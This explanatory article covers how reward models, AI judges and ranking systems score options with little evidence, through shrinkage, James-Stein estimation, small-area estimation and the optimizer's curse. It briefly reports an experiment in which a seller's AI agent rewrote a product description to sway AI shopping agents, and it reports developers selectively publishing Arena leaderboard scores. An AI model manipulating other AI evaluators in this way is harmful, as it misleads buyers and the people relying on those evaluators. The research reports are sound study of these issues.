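# How reward models, AI judges and ranking systems treat options with little supporting evidence

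## The three kinds of evaluator and what counts as supporting evidence

Reward models, AI judges and ranking systems all score or rank options, which may be products, posts, answers to a question or AI models. A reward model gives a response a numerical score, which developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs. An AI judge is a language model prompted to score, compare or choose among options. A ranking system orders options using recorded ratings, clicks or votes. All three regularly have to compare an option that has plenty of evidence with one that has very little.

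Suppose an online shop that allows half-star ratings sells two kettles, one with an average of 4.6 stars from 150 buyers and the other with 4.9 from six. Sorting by average puts the six-rating kettle first, but a single new one-star rating would lower its average to about 4.4, while the same rating would leave the other kettle at 4.6. The right order depends on information the averages leave out, chiefly how good the shop's kettles usually are and how much they vary. It also depends on whether the choice is for someone who needs one kettle today or for a shop that will sell thousands and can learn from each sale.

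### How each evaluator gets its score

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its text output with a single score, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, explain. The model takes in a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). Nobody supplies correct values of r. The training data are comparisons, in which a person or another AI model looked at two responses to the same prompt and picked the better one. To get from picks to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

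P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the model so that the recorded picks become as probable as possible. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring how uncertain reward models are, gives the standard loss as the average, over all training pairs, of

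−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the response that the annotator picked and y⁻ the one that lost. A pair in which the winner's score is two points higher contributes 0.13 to this average. If the winner's score is two points lower, the contribution is 2.13, so confident mistakes dominate the training signal.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it, and a reward of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. For options with little supporting evidence, it matters more that the model outputs only a single number. One of the datasets in *RewardUQ* holds about 62,000 comparisons, which is small next to the range of things people ask language models. A response gets one number whether its subject appears in thousands of those comparisons or in none. Developers then use that number in reinforcement learning, or to pick the highest-scoring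 of several sampled responses, without knowing whether the comparisons covered the subject.

An AI judge needs no such training, only a prompt. The prompt can ask for a separate score for each option or a choice between two, and the format matters a good deal. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested both formats with GPT-5 on the same 7,000 pairs of responses. In one, the model scored each response from 0 to 100, and in the other it read both and answered A, B or tie. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs and the direct comparisons on 3.9%. Direct comparison captured 61.2% of the improvement that a perfect selector would make over a random pick, compared with 21.1% for separate scores. About 500 of the pairs were deliberately easy, which inflates the overall figures, and the gain was less dependable when the judge had to pick one response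 out of four. Still, many of the ties seem to have come from coarse scoring, because the judge used only about 20 distinct values on the 0–100 scale in Landesberg's main benchmark.

A newer variety, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models in October 2026 and found that all of them sometimes changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was reversed.

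Ranking systems start from records of what people did. The simplest method is an average. Amazon used an unweighted average for its star ratings until 2015, according to GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*. Amazon says the ratings now come from models that consider factors including how recent a review is and whether the reviewer bought the product.

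Social media feeds mostly rank by predicted behaviour. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes how X's pipeline gathers some 1,700 candidate posts for a reader and estimates how likely the reader is to engage with each in various ways. Each post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights that X published in 2023, including 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. (X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in August 2026.) Under the 2023 weights, a post with a 2% chance of a reply, 3% of a retweet and 10% of a like would get 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.35 from these three. The 2% prediction adds the same 0.27 whether it rests on a long history or is close to a guess. It is hard to tell from outside whether other parts of the system make up for this. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points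 at which running code in X's 2025 release depends on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release, and the components that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect.

Other rankings are based on votes. Arena's *FAQ* describes a public AI leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for one. The site converts the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings, using the same formula as reward models but applying it to whole AI models instead of individual responses. Unlike a reward model's score, each leaderboard rating summarises votes on the specific model being rated, so the site can count those votes and calculate a confidence interval for the rating.

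### Four kinds of evidence

An option can be well documented in at least four ways, and having one kind of evidence does not guarantee the others.

The most obvious kind of evidence is observations of the option itself, such as ratings, clicks or votes. One kettle has 150 observations and the other has six. A post published on X a minute ago has none.

X can still score that post because its evaluator was trained on similar data. The ranking model that Li and Gao reconstruct uses several thousand features of the reader, the author, the post and past engagement, so a new post by a familiar sort of author on a familiar subject resembles examples in the training data. Older recommenders often can't make use of such similarities. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) outlines the traditional design, in which each item is just an ID number.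 The system infers the item's properties from past interactions, and a new item has none. Coverage is how well the training data represent the options that an evaluator will later have to score.

Another kind of supporting evidence is the description in the prompt. A reward model rarely lacks this, since the whole response is in its input. But a complete, detailed answer about Faroese grammar can still be unlike any comparison in the training set. For an AI judge that picks products, the description may be most of the available evidence. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop where AI shopping agents chose among eight products, with prices, average ratings and review counts in view. They then had another AI agent, acting for a seller, rewrite one product's description. This raised the product's share of purchases by 2.5 to 6 percentage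 points on average, depending on the shopping model, although the product had gained no new ratings. The rise was significant in only a quarter of the experiments. The set-up also shows how observations can turn into description, since the shopping agent sees the text "150 reviews" but has not read the reviews.

The last kind is fame in pretraining text, meaning how often an option's name occurs in the text a language model first learned from. Researchers can seldom measure this, because most developers keep their training data private. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) used OLMo, a model family with public training data, and counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Overall, mentions tracked Wikipedia pageviews closely, with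 a rank correlation of about 0.76. Among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, the correlation was only 0.10. Some drop is expected in any narrow slice of the data, but the correlation was still 0.41 among the 200 most-mentioned entities. For obscure entities, then, the number of mentions in the training text is a poor guide to how many people look them up.

When the researchers asked the larger OLMo model which of two entities was more popular, its answers correlated with the mention counts at about 0.80. This suggests that a language model comparing options can use evidence that is not in the prompt and is only loosely related to the product's buyers. It does not show that the model rates famous things as better, because the question was about popularity.

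### Lower scores, less accurate scores and fewer selections

The complaint that an evaluator is unfair to obscure options can refer to three different effects.

An option with little supporting evidence can get a lower score than an equally good, well-documented one, and some systems do this on purpose. According to TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the documentation of a leaderboard for text-to-speech models, the site pulls ratings slightly toward the average, and the pull fades within a few hundred votes. Without it, a newcomer that had won all its matches would get an infinite rating, because the sigmoid that converts rating differences into win probabilities reaches 100% only at infinity. The pull lowers that newcomer's rating but raises the rating of one that has lost every match, so a deliberate adjustment for little evidence doesn't always lower the score.

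A less accurate score is not necessarily a lower one. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) compared language models' recommendation performance for books, clothing, electronics and kitchen goods. Performance was generally better where the items' names appeared more often in a large public text corpus. The four categories differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that name frequency was the cause. Even if it was, the result shows only that errors are larger for rarer items, not whether the scores are too high or too low. An evaluator that knows little about an option may overrate it as easily as underrate it, and an overrated option is more likely to be ranked first.

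The third effect is a lower chance of selection, which depends on the rule that turns scores into choices. Suppose a new model has a rating of 1560, give or take 60, and an established one has 1530, give or take 10. Arena sorts by rating, so it would list the new model first, with a note that the two could be in either order. TTS Arena sorts by the bottom of the interval, which is 1500 for the new model and 1520 for the established one, so it would list the established model first. If the new model had fewer than 100 votes, it would not appear on the TTS Arena board.

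A judge can also choose poorly between responses even when its scores correlate fairly well with reference scores. Across 5,000 prompts, the GPT-5 judge in Landesberg's study had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. It picked the best of four responses to a given prompt 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picking. Most of the variation in the scores was between prompts, and knowing that a prompt tends to get bad answers doesn't help a judge choose among those answers.

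Finding one of these effects therefore does not establish the others. In particular, it is not necessarily a mistake for a system to seldom select obscure options. Showing that it is a mistake requires comparing the selections with how good the options really were.

### Uncertainty that more data would reduce

Suppose individual ratings of a kettle have a standard deviation of about 0.8 stars, because buyers differ in taste and luck. With six ratings, the standard error of the average is 0.8/√6, or about 0.33 stars. With 150 ratings, it is 0.8/√150, or about 0.07 stars. This part of the uncertainty, called epistemic, shrinks as ratings come in. The variation between individual ratings does not, so a shop with a million ratings would know the kettle's average almost exactly but still could not say whether the next buyer will like it.

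Reward models face the same split. *RewardUQ* gives the usual decomposition, in which X is a pair of responses, Y is the annotator's pick (1 or 0) and θ stands for the model's parameters, about which the training data leave some doubt:

Var(Y | X) = Var_θ(E[Y | X, θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | X, θ])

The first term on the right, the epistemic term, measures how much the predictions differ between versions of the model that all fit the training data. The second term is the noise that remains within each version. Suppose there are two equally plausible versions. If both put the chance that people prefer response A at 50%, the epistemic term is 0 and the noise term is 0.25. If one puts it at 90% and the other at 10%, the epistemic term is 0.16 and the noise term is 0.09. The average prediction is 50% and the total is 0.25 in both cases. In the first case, people are divided over the two responses, so collecting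 more comparisons will not help. In the second, the model has had too little data to determine what people prefer. A single score cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers often train several reward models and measure how much they disagree.

There are four main views on what an evaluator should do when this epistemic uncertainty is large. The first is to pull scores based on little evidence toward the average of similar options, because that average is the best guess available. The second is to penalise uncertainty, so that an option ranks high only if it is both good and well tested. The third is to correct for popularity, because people can only click on what a system has shown them, which makes the record unreliable. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) gives the example of a jazz lover whose system recommends only pop, so the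 log contains no jazz. The fourth is to give little-tested options a bonus, since trying them is how anyone learns whether they are good. The literature review in *RewardUQ* shows that both penalties and bonuses are used for reward models. The four views differ on whether similar options are a fair guide to this one, whether the amount of evidence reflects quality or only past exposure, how much worse it is to pick a bad option than to miss a good one, and whether anyone will learn from the choice in time to use what they learn.

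## The case for pulling thinly supported scores toward the average

Statisticians use the term shrinkage for pulling a score toward the average, and the pull is stronger when there is less evidence. A product's own reviews are only part of the evidence about it. For a phone case with six reviews, the ratings of thousands of other phone cases are evidence too. If very few of those cases deserve 4.9 stars, a case rated 4.9 by six buyers is probably a good one that got some lucky reviews.

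### How far to pull

The usual model has two parts. The true quality of a product, θ, is the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of buyers. Across products, θ follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and this distribution is the prior. Each individual rating equals θ plus noise with variance σ², because buyers differ. The average of n ratings, x̄, therefore has variance σ²/n around θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two distributions together, so the probability of any value of θ, once the ratings are in, is proportional to

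exp(−(θ − m)² / 2τ² − n(x̄ − θ)² / 2σ²)

The exponent is quadratic in θ, which makes the result another normal distribution. Its centre is the posterior mean, an average of m and x̄ in which each has a weight equal to one divided by its variance:

posterior mean = (m/τ² + n·x̄/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by σ², and writing k for σ²/τ², gives a simpler form:

posterior mean = m + [n/(n + k)] (x̄ − m)

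Pulling scores toward the average gives the same result as adding k imaginary reviews, all exactly average, to every product's record. When buyers disagree a lot and products differ little, k is large, and a product needs many real reviews before its score can move far from the average.

Derek Powell and colleagues, who ran experiments on how shoppers use review counts, published figures for phone accessories on Amazon that can fill in the formula. The mean rating is 3.73 stars, the standard deviation of the products' averages is 0.712, and the standard deviation of reviewers' ratings of a product is 1.312. That makes k = 1.312²/0.712², or about 3.4. Here are four accessories, the first two with the same ratings as the kettles in the introduction:

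| Option | Average rating | Reviews | Weight on own average | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 150 | 0.98 | 4.58 |
| B | 4.9 | 6 | 0.64 | 4.48 |
| C | 3.1 | 154 | 0.98 | 3.11 |
| D | 3.1 | 29 | 0.90 | 3.17 |

Option B falls just behind A. Under the model, B still has a 41% chance of being the better product, and it would come out ahead if it had ten reviews instead of six, averaging 4.9.

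C and D have the same average, but D gets the higher score despite having far fewer reviews. Both averages are below 3.73, so the formula pulls both scores up, and it pulls D's up more. A shopper who picks C because more people have reviewed it is choosing the option the formula scores lower. Like the pull in TTS Arena's ratings, shrinkage lowers the scores of thinly supported options that look above average and raises the scores of those that look below it.

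These scores are given to two decimals but are less precise than that. The 0.712 is the spread of observed averages, which includes some reviewer noise as well as real differences between products, so the true prior standard deviation is somewhat smaller. If a typical accessory had about 20 reviews, the corrected figure would be about 0.65, which would raise k to about 4.1, lower B to 4.43 and leave A at 4.58. The normal distribution also ignores the five-star limit, so it gives B about an 11% chance of having a true quality above five stars.

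The prior mean matters more. With k fixed at 3.4, B ranks above A when the average accessory has more than about 4.04 stars. At a prior mean of 4.3, B would get 4.68 and A 4.59. We can't determine the right prior mean from the reviews of A and B, because it depends on the ratings of the other products.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for scoring language models, gives the standard justification for using the posterior mean, which is that it has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate. A simpler argument comes from choice. Someone who is buying one accessory today, and whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its quality, does best on average by choosing the one with the highest posterior mean, however uncertain that estimate is. Penalising or rewarding uncertainty requires a further reason, such as a special dislike of bad outcomes or a chance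 to learn from the purchase.

### Stein's result and the baseball players

The calculation so far assumes a known prior. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published an estimator whose guarantee holds without that assumption.

Suppose there are p unknown quantities θ₁ to θₚ, where p is at least three, and a single measurement Xᵢ of each, with normal noise of variance 1. Choose any guesses μᵢ at all. The James-Stein estimate of each quantity is

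μᵢ + (1 − (p − 2)/S)(Xᵢ − μᵢ), where S = Σ(Xⱼ − μⱼ)²

The raw measurements have an expected total squared error of p. James and Stein showed that their estimator's expected total is lower than p whatever the true values are, and however bad the guesses. It is at most

p − (p − 2)² / (p − 2 + Σ(θⱼ − μⱼ)²)

With 18 quantities and perfect guesses, the expected error falls from 18 to 2. If every guess is off by three standard deviations, it still falls slightly, to at most 16.6.

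This sounds like getting something for nothing. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explained it as a version of the Bayesian formula in which the measurements themselves supply the strength of the pull. If the true values are spread around the guesses with variance τ², the right fraction to remove from each deviation is 1/(1 + τ²). Nobody knows τ², but S contains information about it, because the measurements scatter around the guesses through both real differences and noise. On average, (p − 2)/S equals the fraction required. When the measurements scatter no more than noise alone would make them, the estimator pulls hard. When they scatter widely, it hardly pulls. (In extreme cases (p − 2)/S exceeds 1 and would push an estimate out the other side of its guess, so statisticians cap it at 1.)

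Efron and Morris wanted to show that the gain was worth having in practice. The statistician John Tukey had said in 1972 that it would be no more than ten percent. Efron and Morris took 18 major league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and used those results to predict each player's batting average, the share of at-bats that end in a hit, for the rest of the season. They first transformed the results so that each had roughly equal noise. The formula then moved each player's result 79% of the way to the average of the 18.

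The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was closer to the later result for 15 of the 18 players. This is a single small example, which Efron and Morris called contrived. But they said they had tried only three examples for the paper and reported all of them, and they had included Roberto Clemente, a known star, because an extreme case should be harder for the method.

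In the earlier formula, a weight of 21% after 45 at-bats implies a k of about 170. For phone accessories, k is 3.4, so six reviews get a weight of 64%. Whether the evidence is thin depends on how noisy each observation is and how much the options really differ, as well as on the number of observations.

Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage did worse. He had hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats, the estimator cut this to .290, and he hit .346 from then on. The guarantee covers only the total error, and the expected error for one member in a group of p can be as much as p/4 times that of the raw measurement. Efron and Morris therefore tried a limited version, which stops an estimate from moving more than a set distance from the player's own record. One setting, which keeps 80% of the expected reduction in error, put Clemente at .351. It also increased the error for Thurman Munson,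 who had started at .178 and went on to hit .316, and the total error was somewhat higher than with full shrinkage. A tighter limit gives better estimates for players who really are exceptional, but it corrects less for starts that were only lucky or unlucky.

Clemente had been an exceptional hitter for years, so the average of 17 other players was a poor prior for him. An evaluator makes the same mistake when it treats a reliable maker's new product as average.

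### Equal evidence leaves the order unchanged

The shrunken estimates had 71% less error than the raw averages but ranked the 18 players in the same order. Clemente was still first at .290, and Alvis, whose raw average was .156, was still last at .239. The order stayed the same because every player had 45 at-bats, so every estimate moved the same fraction of the way toward the same average.

The same thing happens when developers test AI models on a benchmark. Hariri and colleagues consider models that each answer the same questions N times, and start from a uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally likely. For right-or-wrong questions, the posterior mean for a question is the number of correct answers plus one, divided by N + 2. A model that averages 8 correct answers out of 10 goes from 80% to 75%, and one that averages 6 goes from 60% to 58%. They prove that this estimate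 always ranks models in the same order as the plain average, and that the same holds for graded answers. The Bayesian calculation adds a measure of uncertainty, which they use to avoid declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

The result requires a common prior as well as equal samples. Hariri and colleagues suggest that results from an older version of a model could serve as a prior for the new one. If each model on a leaderboard had a prior from its own predecessor, two models with equal scores on the same test could get different estimates.

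Shrinkage can change a ranking a great deal when the amount of evidence varies widely between options, as it does in most rankings of products and posts. Efron and Morris also analysed blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. Small samples had put cities at both extremes of the list, and shrinkage moved them toward the middle. The city with the highest raw rate had 29% more infections than its age distribution would predict, but its standard error was 30 percentage points. After shrinkage its estimate was 3.5% above the prediction, and it dropped to twelfth. A city at 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points, moved into first place. At the other end, a city at 30% below the prediction, with a much larger sample, replaced the one with the lowest raw rate, which was 67% below.

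### Choosing what to shrink toward

A single average is a crude target when more is known about each option. National statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, because governments want figures for small towns where a national survey may reach only a few households.

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot worked on estimating income for small places at the US Census Bureau in the 1970s. The 1970 census had asked a 20% sample of people about income, and the results helped decide how much federal money each local government received. In a place with 100 inhabitants, the sampling error of average income was about 30%. Using the county's average for every small place in it would give more stable estimates but ignore any differences between those places.

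The Fay-Herriot model combines the two. Rao and Molina, in *Small Area Estimation Methods, Applications and Practical Demonstration*, write it in two steps. The true value for place i, here the logarithm of average income, equals a regression prediction plus a deviation peculiar to that place. The survey estimate then equals the true value plus sampling error. The best estimate is

γᵢ × (survey estimate) + (1 − γᵢ) × (regression prediction), with γᵢ = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + ψᵢ)

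Here σᵥ² is the variance of the places' deviations from the regression, and ψᵢ is the sampling variance for place i. If ψᵢ equals σ²/n, then γᵢ is n/(n + k) again, with σᵥ² in place of τ². The only change is that each place now has its own target, which depends on what is known about it. A place with no survey data gets the regression's prediction.

The possible predictors of a place's income were the county's average income, the value of housing in the place and its county, and income reported on tax returns. Better predictors reduced the weight given to the survey. In Kansas, σᵥ² was 0.064 when county income was the only predictor and 0.020 with all of them. The formula Fay and Herriot used gives a place of 200 people a sampling variance of 0.045, so its own survey result would get a weight of 59% in the first case and 31% in the second. Similarly, the more accurately a shop can predict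 a product's quality from its maker, materials and price, the less it should change its estimate in response to six reviews.

In 1973 the government took a complete census of a random sample of places, so the estimates could be checked against figures close to the truth. In the 17 places with fewer than 500 people that Rao and Molina list, the average error was 28.6% for the survey estimates, 31.6% for the county averages and 22.0% for the combined estimates. In seven places with 500 to 999 people, it was 19.1%, 19.3% and 15.6% respectively. The combined estimates tended to be too high, partly because the special census, unlike the 1970 census, did not fill in missing incomes.

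Here too, combining the estimates reduced error on average, but in seven of the 17 smallest places the combined estimate was worse than the survey alone. In one place, the survey estimate had an error of 60.7% and the county estimate 99.7%, so combining them gave an error of 78.7%.

The method also could not make scarce data reliable. In its *Review of the Bureau of the Census Methodology* (1978), the federal audit office (GAO) judged the reliability of the income estimates for small communities to be questionable and warned that the money could be going to the wrong places.

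The Census Bureau still uses this approach to estimate the number of people in poverty in each county. According to its *2010–2024 County-Level Estimation Details*, staff predict the number from tax returns, food-assistance records, population and the 2000 census, then take a weighted average of the prediction and the county's survey result. The weight on the prediction is the sampling variance divided by the total variance, as in the formula above. If the survey found no poor children in a county, they use only the prediction to estimate child poverty there. In January 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) released estimates for 3,143 counties and 13,126 school districts, which the Department of Education uses to allocate money for schools with many poor children.

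The Census Bureau uses one year of survey data for every county, though it could use several years for small counties, as its ordinary published estimates do. It reasons that dividing up funds amounts to comparing counties, and that a comparison needs figures on a common basis. This choice is relevant to any ranking system. An online shop faces it when comparing this year's reviews of a new kettle with ten years of reviews of an old one.

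### Unbiased given the evidence, biased given the truth

Much of the dispute over whether evaluators are unfair to obscure options arises because "biased" has two meanings. Suppose a phone accessory's true quality is 4.6 stars. Its posterior mean, averaged over all the ways its reviews might have turned out, will be about 4.58 with 150 reviews and 4.29 with six. The product is equally good in both cases, but having fewer reviews lowers its score by 0.29 stars. The seller has grounds to call this a bias against new products.

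A buyer doesn't know an accessory's true quality and sees only its 4.9 average from six reviews. If the prior is right, accessories with that record have an average true quality of 4.48, which is the score that shrinkage gives. Showing 4.9 would overrate them by 0.42 stars on average.

The posterior mean is unbiased given the evidence but biased given the truth, and the raw average is the reverse. No estimate can be unbiased in both senses unless it has no error, which is impossible with six reviews. The seller's complaint is about bias given the truth, which averages over every set of reviews that one good product might have received. The buyer's question is about bias given the evidence, which averages over every product that might have received these reviews.

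The bias given the truth has a simple formula:

average estimate − θ = [k/(n + k)] (m − θ)

Pulling scores toward the prior mean, m, biases them downward for products that are better than m and upward for those that are worse. An accessory that deserves 3.0 stars and has six reviews will score 3.26 on average. These errors cancel out over all products if m is correct, but the makers of good products still receive scores that are too low on average.

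In return for the bias, the estimate becomes less erratic. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, an audit of priors supplied by language models, give the exact terms of the trade. For a particular option, shrinkage lowers the expected squared error whenever

(θ − m)² ≤ 2τ² + σ²/n

For an accessory with six reviews, the shrunken score has a lower expected squared error than the raw average if the accessory's true quality is within 1.14 stars of the mean, or between 2.59 and 4.87. The product that deserves 4.6 is inside this range. Its shrunken score is too low on average, and is closer to 4.6 than the raw average is only about 41% of the time. But the raw average varies more and has more large errors, which count heavily when squared, so its expected squared error is 0.29, compared with 0.22 for the shrunken score. Only outstanding or terrible products get a less accurate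 score from shrinking by this measure.

The seller has a better argument about rank than about accuracy. Suppose the 4.6 product with six reviews competes with one that deserves 4.4 and has 150 reviews. Ranking by raw average would put the better product below the worse one about 36% of the time, compared with about 61% for ranking by posterior mean.

The example shows a real drawback, but it starts from a thinly reviewed product that is known to be better, and a ranking system can't identify those products. The six-review products with high averages include some that deserve 4.6 and many more that deserve less. Ranking by raw average treats all of those scores as deserved, so it favours the products with the luckiest reviews, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. The buyer's sense of "unbiased" seems more useful to someone who has to choose on today's evidence, while the seller's sense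 matters more to a shop that could find out, at modest cost, which of its new products deserve 4.6.

### When the prior is wrong

The case for pulling thinly supported scores toward the average depends on the prior being right. The James-Stein result does not remove this problem, because it guarantees only a lower total error than raw measurements would have. The estimate can still treat some kinds of option unfairly, and another estimate might do better.

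Suppose handmade phone cases deserve 4.4 stars on average, but the evaluator pulls their scores toward 3.73, the average for all accessories. With six reviews each, the cases will score 0.24 stars too low on average. These errors don't cancel out, because the class as a whole is better than the average accessory. Even given the reviews, the scores are biased for anyone who knows the cases are handmade. At 150 reviews the shortfall is only about 0.01 stars. Nearly all the error from a wrong prior mean falls on thinly supported options, so if a neglected kind of product is also better than average, shrinkage will keep underrating it until it gets more reviews. The correct mean may also depend on the number of observations, as it could for hospitals that perform few operations.

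A prior can also be too narrow. If the evaluator assumed a standard deviation of 0.225 between accessories instead of 0.712, k would rise from 3.4 to about 34. The product that deserves 4.6 would then score 3.86 on average with six reviews, and still only 4.44 with 150. The evaluator would also be overconfident, because a typical 90% interval for the six-review product would run from 3.52 to 4.20 and miss the true value of 4.6.

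An evaluator without a long record of similar options might ask a language model what to expect. Zou and Liu tested this in November 2026 on a related statistical problem. They gave models a description of a dataset and asked for a prior on each coefficient in a regression, such as how strongly a home's size affects its price. Each prior had a best guess, which set the value to shrink the estimate toward, and a standard deviation, which determined how strongly to shrink it. Zou and Liu then combined these priors with small samples, often of just 20 cases, and compared the results with those from standard priors centred on zero.

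The clearest success was on New York City home sales from May and June 2026, which the language model could not have seen in training. With 20 sales, the model's prior reduced prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard method. At 50 sales the gain was 2.2%, and by 100 it had disappeared. On the other three datasets tested for numerical prediction error, the results ranged from slight gains to a clear loss. On California housing data, the average error was 2.16 with the model's prior and 1.73 with the best standard method, although a few extreme cases caused most of that gap.

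The priors that improved predictions also made the intervals less reliable. A loose prior, which barely restricts the coefficients, produced 90% intervals that contained between 89% and 94% of the true coefficients, depending on the dataset. With the language model's tighter priors, the intervals contained only 60% to 81%. Most of the standard tight priors also produced intervals that contained too few of the true coefficients. On the New York data, the language model's prior cut prediction error by about 10% compared with the loose one, so a developer who checked only the predictions would have missed the overconfidence. Overconfident intervals may not matter much for a ranking that uses only the central estimates, but they matter a lot for any rule that uses the width of the interval to penalise or favour an option.

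The standard deviations that the models supplied were a poor guide to their accuracy. Their 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true values, depending on the problem. Zou and Liu found that the average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than one answer, because the errors in different answers had correlations of 0.92 or more. Rewording the question or switching to a model from another company made little difference. Someone who treated the 20 answers as independent evidence would get a prior that was just as wrong and far too narrow.

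Using the data to set the prior's weight helped, which is also how the James-Stein estimator works. In a test where the true coefficients were random, so that the model's guesses could only do harm, this approach did about a quarter as much harm as using the model's own standard deviations. The harm was measured against a standard prior of unit variance, and its size depends on that choice. But on the datasets where the model's guesses were good, its own standard deviations gave predictions 0.5% to 2.5% better.

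The broadest test covered 18 outside datasets, which Zou and Liu chose by a rule fixed in advance. With 20 cases per dataset, the language model's prior clearly beat the best standard method on six datasets, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and made little difference on eight. On the other four it increased the error by 8.8% to 57%, and the two worst were synthetic datasets whose descriptions didn't match how the data had been generated. The percentages may not carry over to reviews, because nearly all these results come from one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the tests estimated regression coefficients rather than product ratings.

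Zou and Liu also tried a simple test for deciding whether to trust each prior, but it accepted two of the four harmful ones. A mixture of the language model's prior and a loose one did better. It shifted weight toward whichever fitted the data, so a bad prior lost influence without anyone having to identify it. Across the outside datasets and sample sizes, the mixture's error was never more than 7.5% above that of the better choice, compared with 13.9% for the accept-or-reject test.

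## The case for penalising uncertain options

Shrinkage gives each option a best guess, but ranking by that guess ignores how uncertain it is. Many researchers who train AI systems on fixed datasets think an evaluator should also subtract something for the uncertainty, an approach they call pessimism. They argue that an option can get the highest score because of error as well as quality. Options with little supporting evidence have the largest errors, so they are chosen too often. Correcting this with shrinkage requires knowing how good such options usually are, which is often unknown. Choosing a bad option can also do more harm than missing a good one. A shop loses little by overlooking a slightly better kettle, but a developer can ruin a language model by training it toward a mistake in its reward model.

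### How selection finds errors

Suppose 20 options all have a true quality of zero. An evaluator's estimates are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 for ten well-documented options and 0.5 for ten thinly supported ones. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate averages about 0.15 among the well-documented options and 0.77 among the thinly supported ones. A thinly supported option ranks first about 99% of the time. One also ranks last equally often, but those errors do no harm because nobody picks the last option.

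Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this problem its name. They showed that someone who always picks the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write V for an estimate, μ for a true value, s for the selected option and b for the option that is really best. Then

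V(s) − μ(s) ≥ V(s) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than the selected option's. The last expression is the error for one fixed option, which averages zero. The expression on the left, which is the overestimate for the selected option, must therefore average zero or more.

The overestimate grows with the number of options, from 0.85 error standard deviations for three equally good options to 1.54 for ten. It shrinks when the options differ in true value. If three options are one error standard deviation apart, the evaluator picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2006) originally reported that last figure as 0.22, but corrected it in 2007 after a consultant pointed out a mistake in their simulation. The overestimate therefore shrinks more slowly,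 as the options move further apart, than the 2006 figure implied.

Errors that all the options share do much less damage, because they don't affect which option is chosen. If a reward model overrates every response to a prompt by two points, it still ranks them in the same order.

When all 20 options are equally good, a bad estimate leads to disappointment but not to a worse choice. If their true qualities vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the thinly supported option with the highest estimate has an average estimate of 0.90 and an average true quality of 0.24. For the well-documented option with the highest estimate, these averages are 0.49 and 0.44 respectively. Ranking by raw estimates usually selects the thinly supported option, even though its true quality is on average only about half as far above the mean.

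### Choosing the best of many leaderboard scores

On the AI leaderboard Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, developers could test several unreleased models anonymously before deciding which to release. A developer that tests many versions and publishes the one with the highest rating benefits from the optimizer's curse, while people who trust the leaderboard are misled.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how common this was. They collected 5,864 of the site's head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025, and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They found 27 private models from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, as well as ten from Google and seven from Amazon. These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' own answers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

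They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. That seems right, since each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, and a gap of 17 or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can publish the higher rating still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of another model got ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

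It is less clear how much a developer could gain this way. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper gives the gain as about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had chosen to give the simulated models. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

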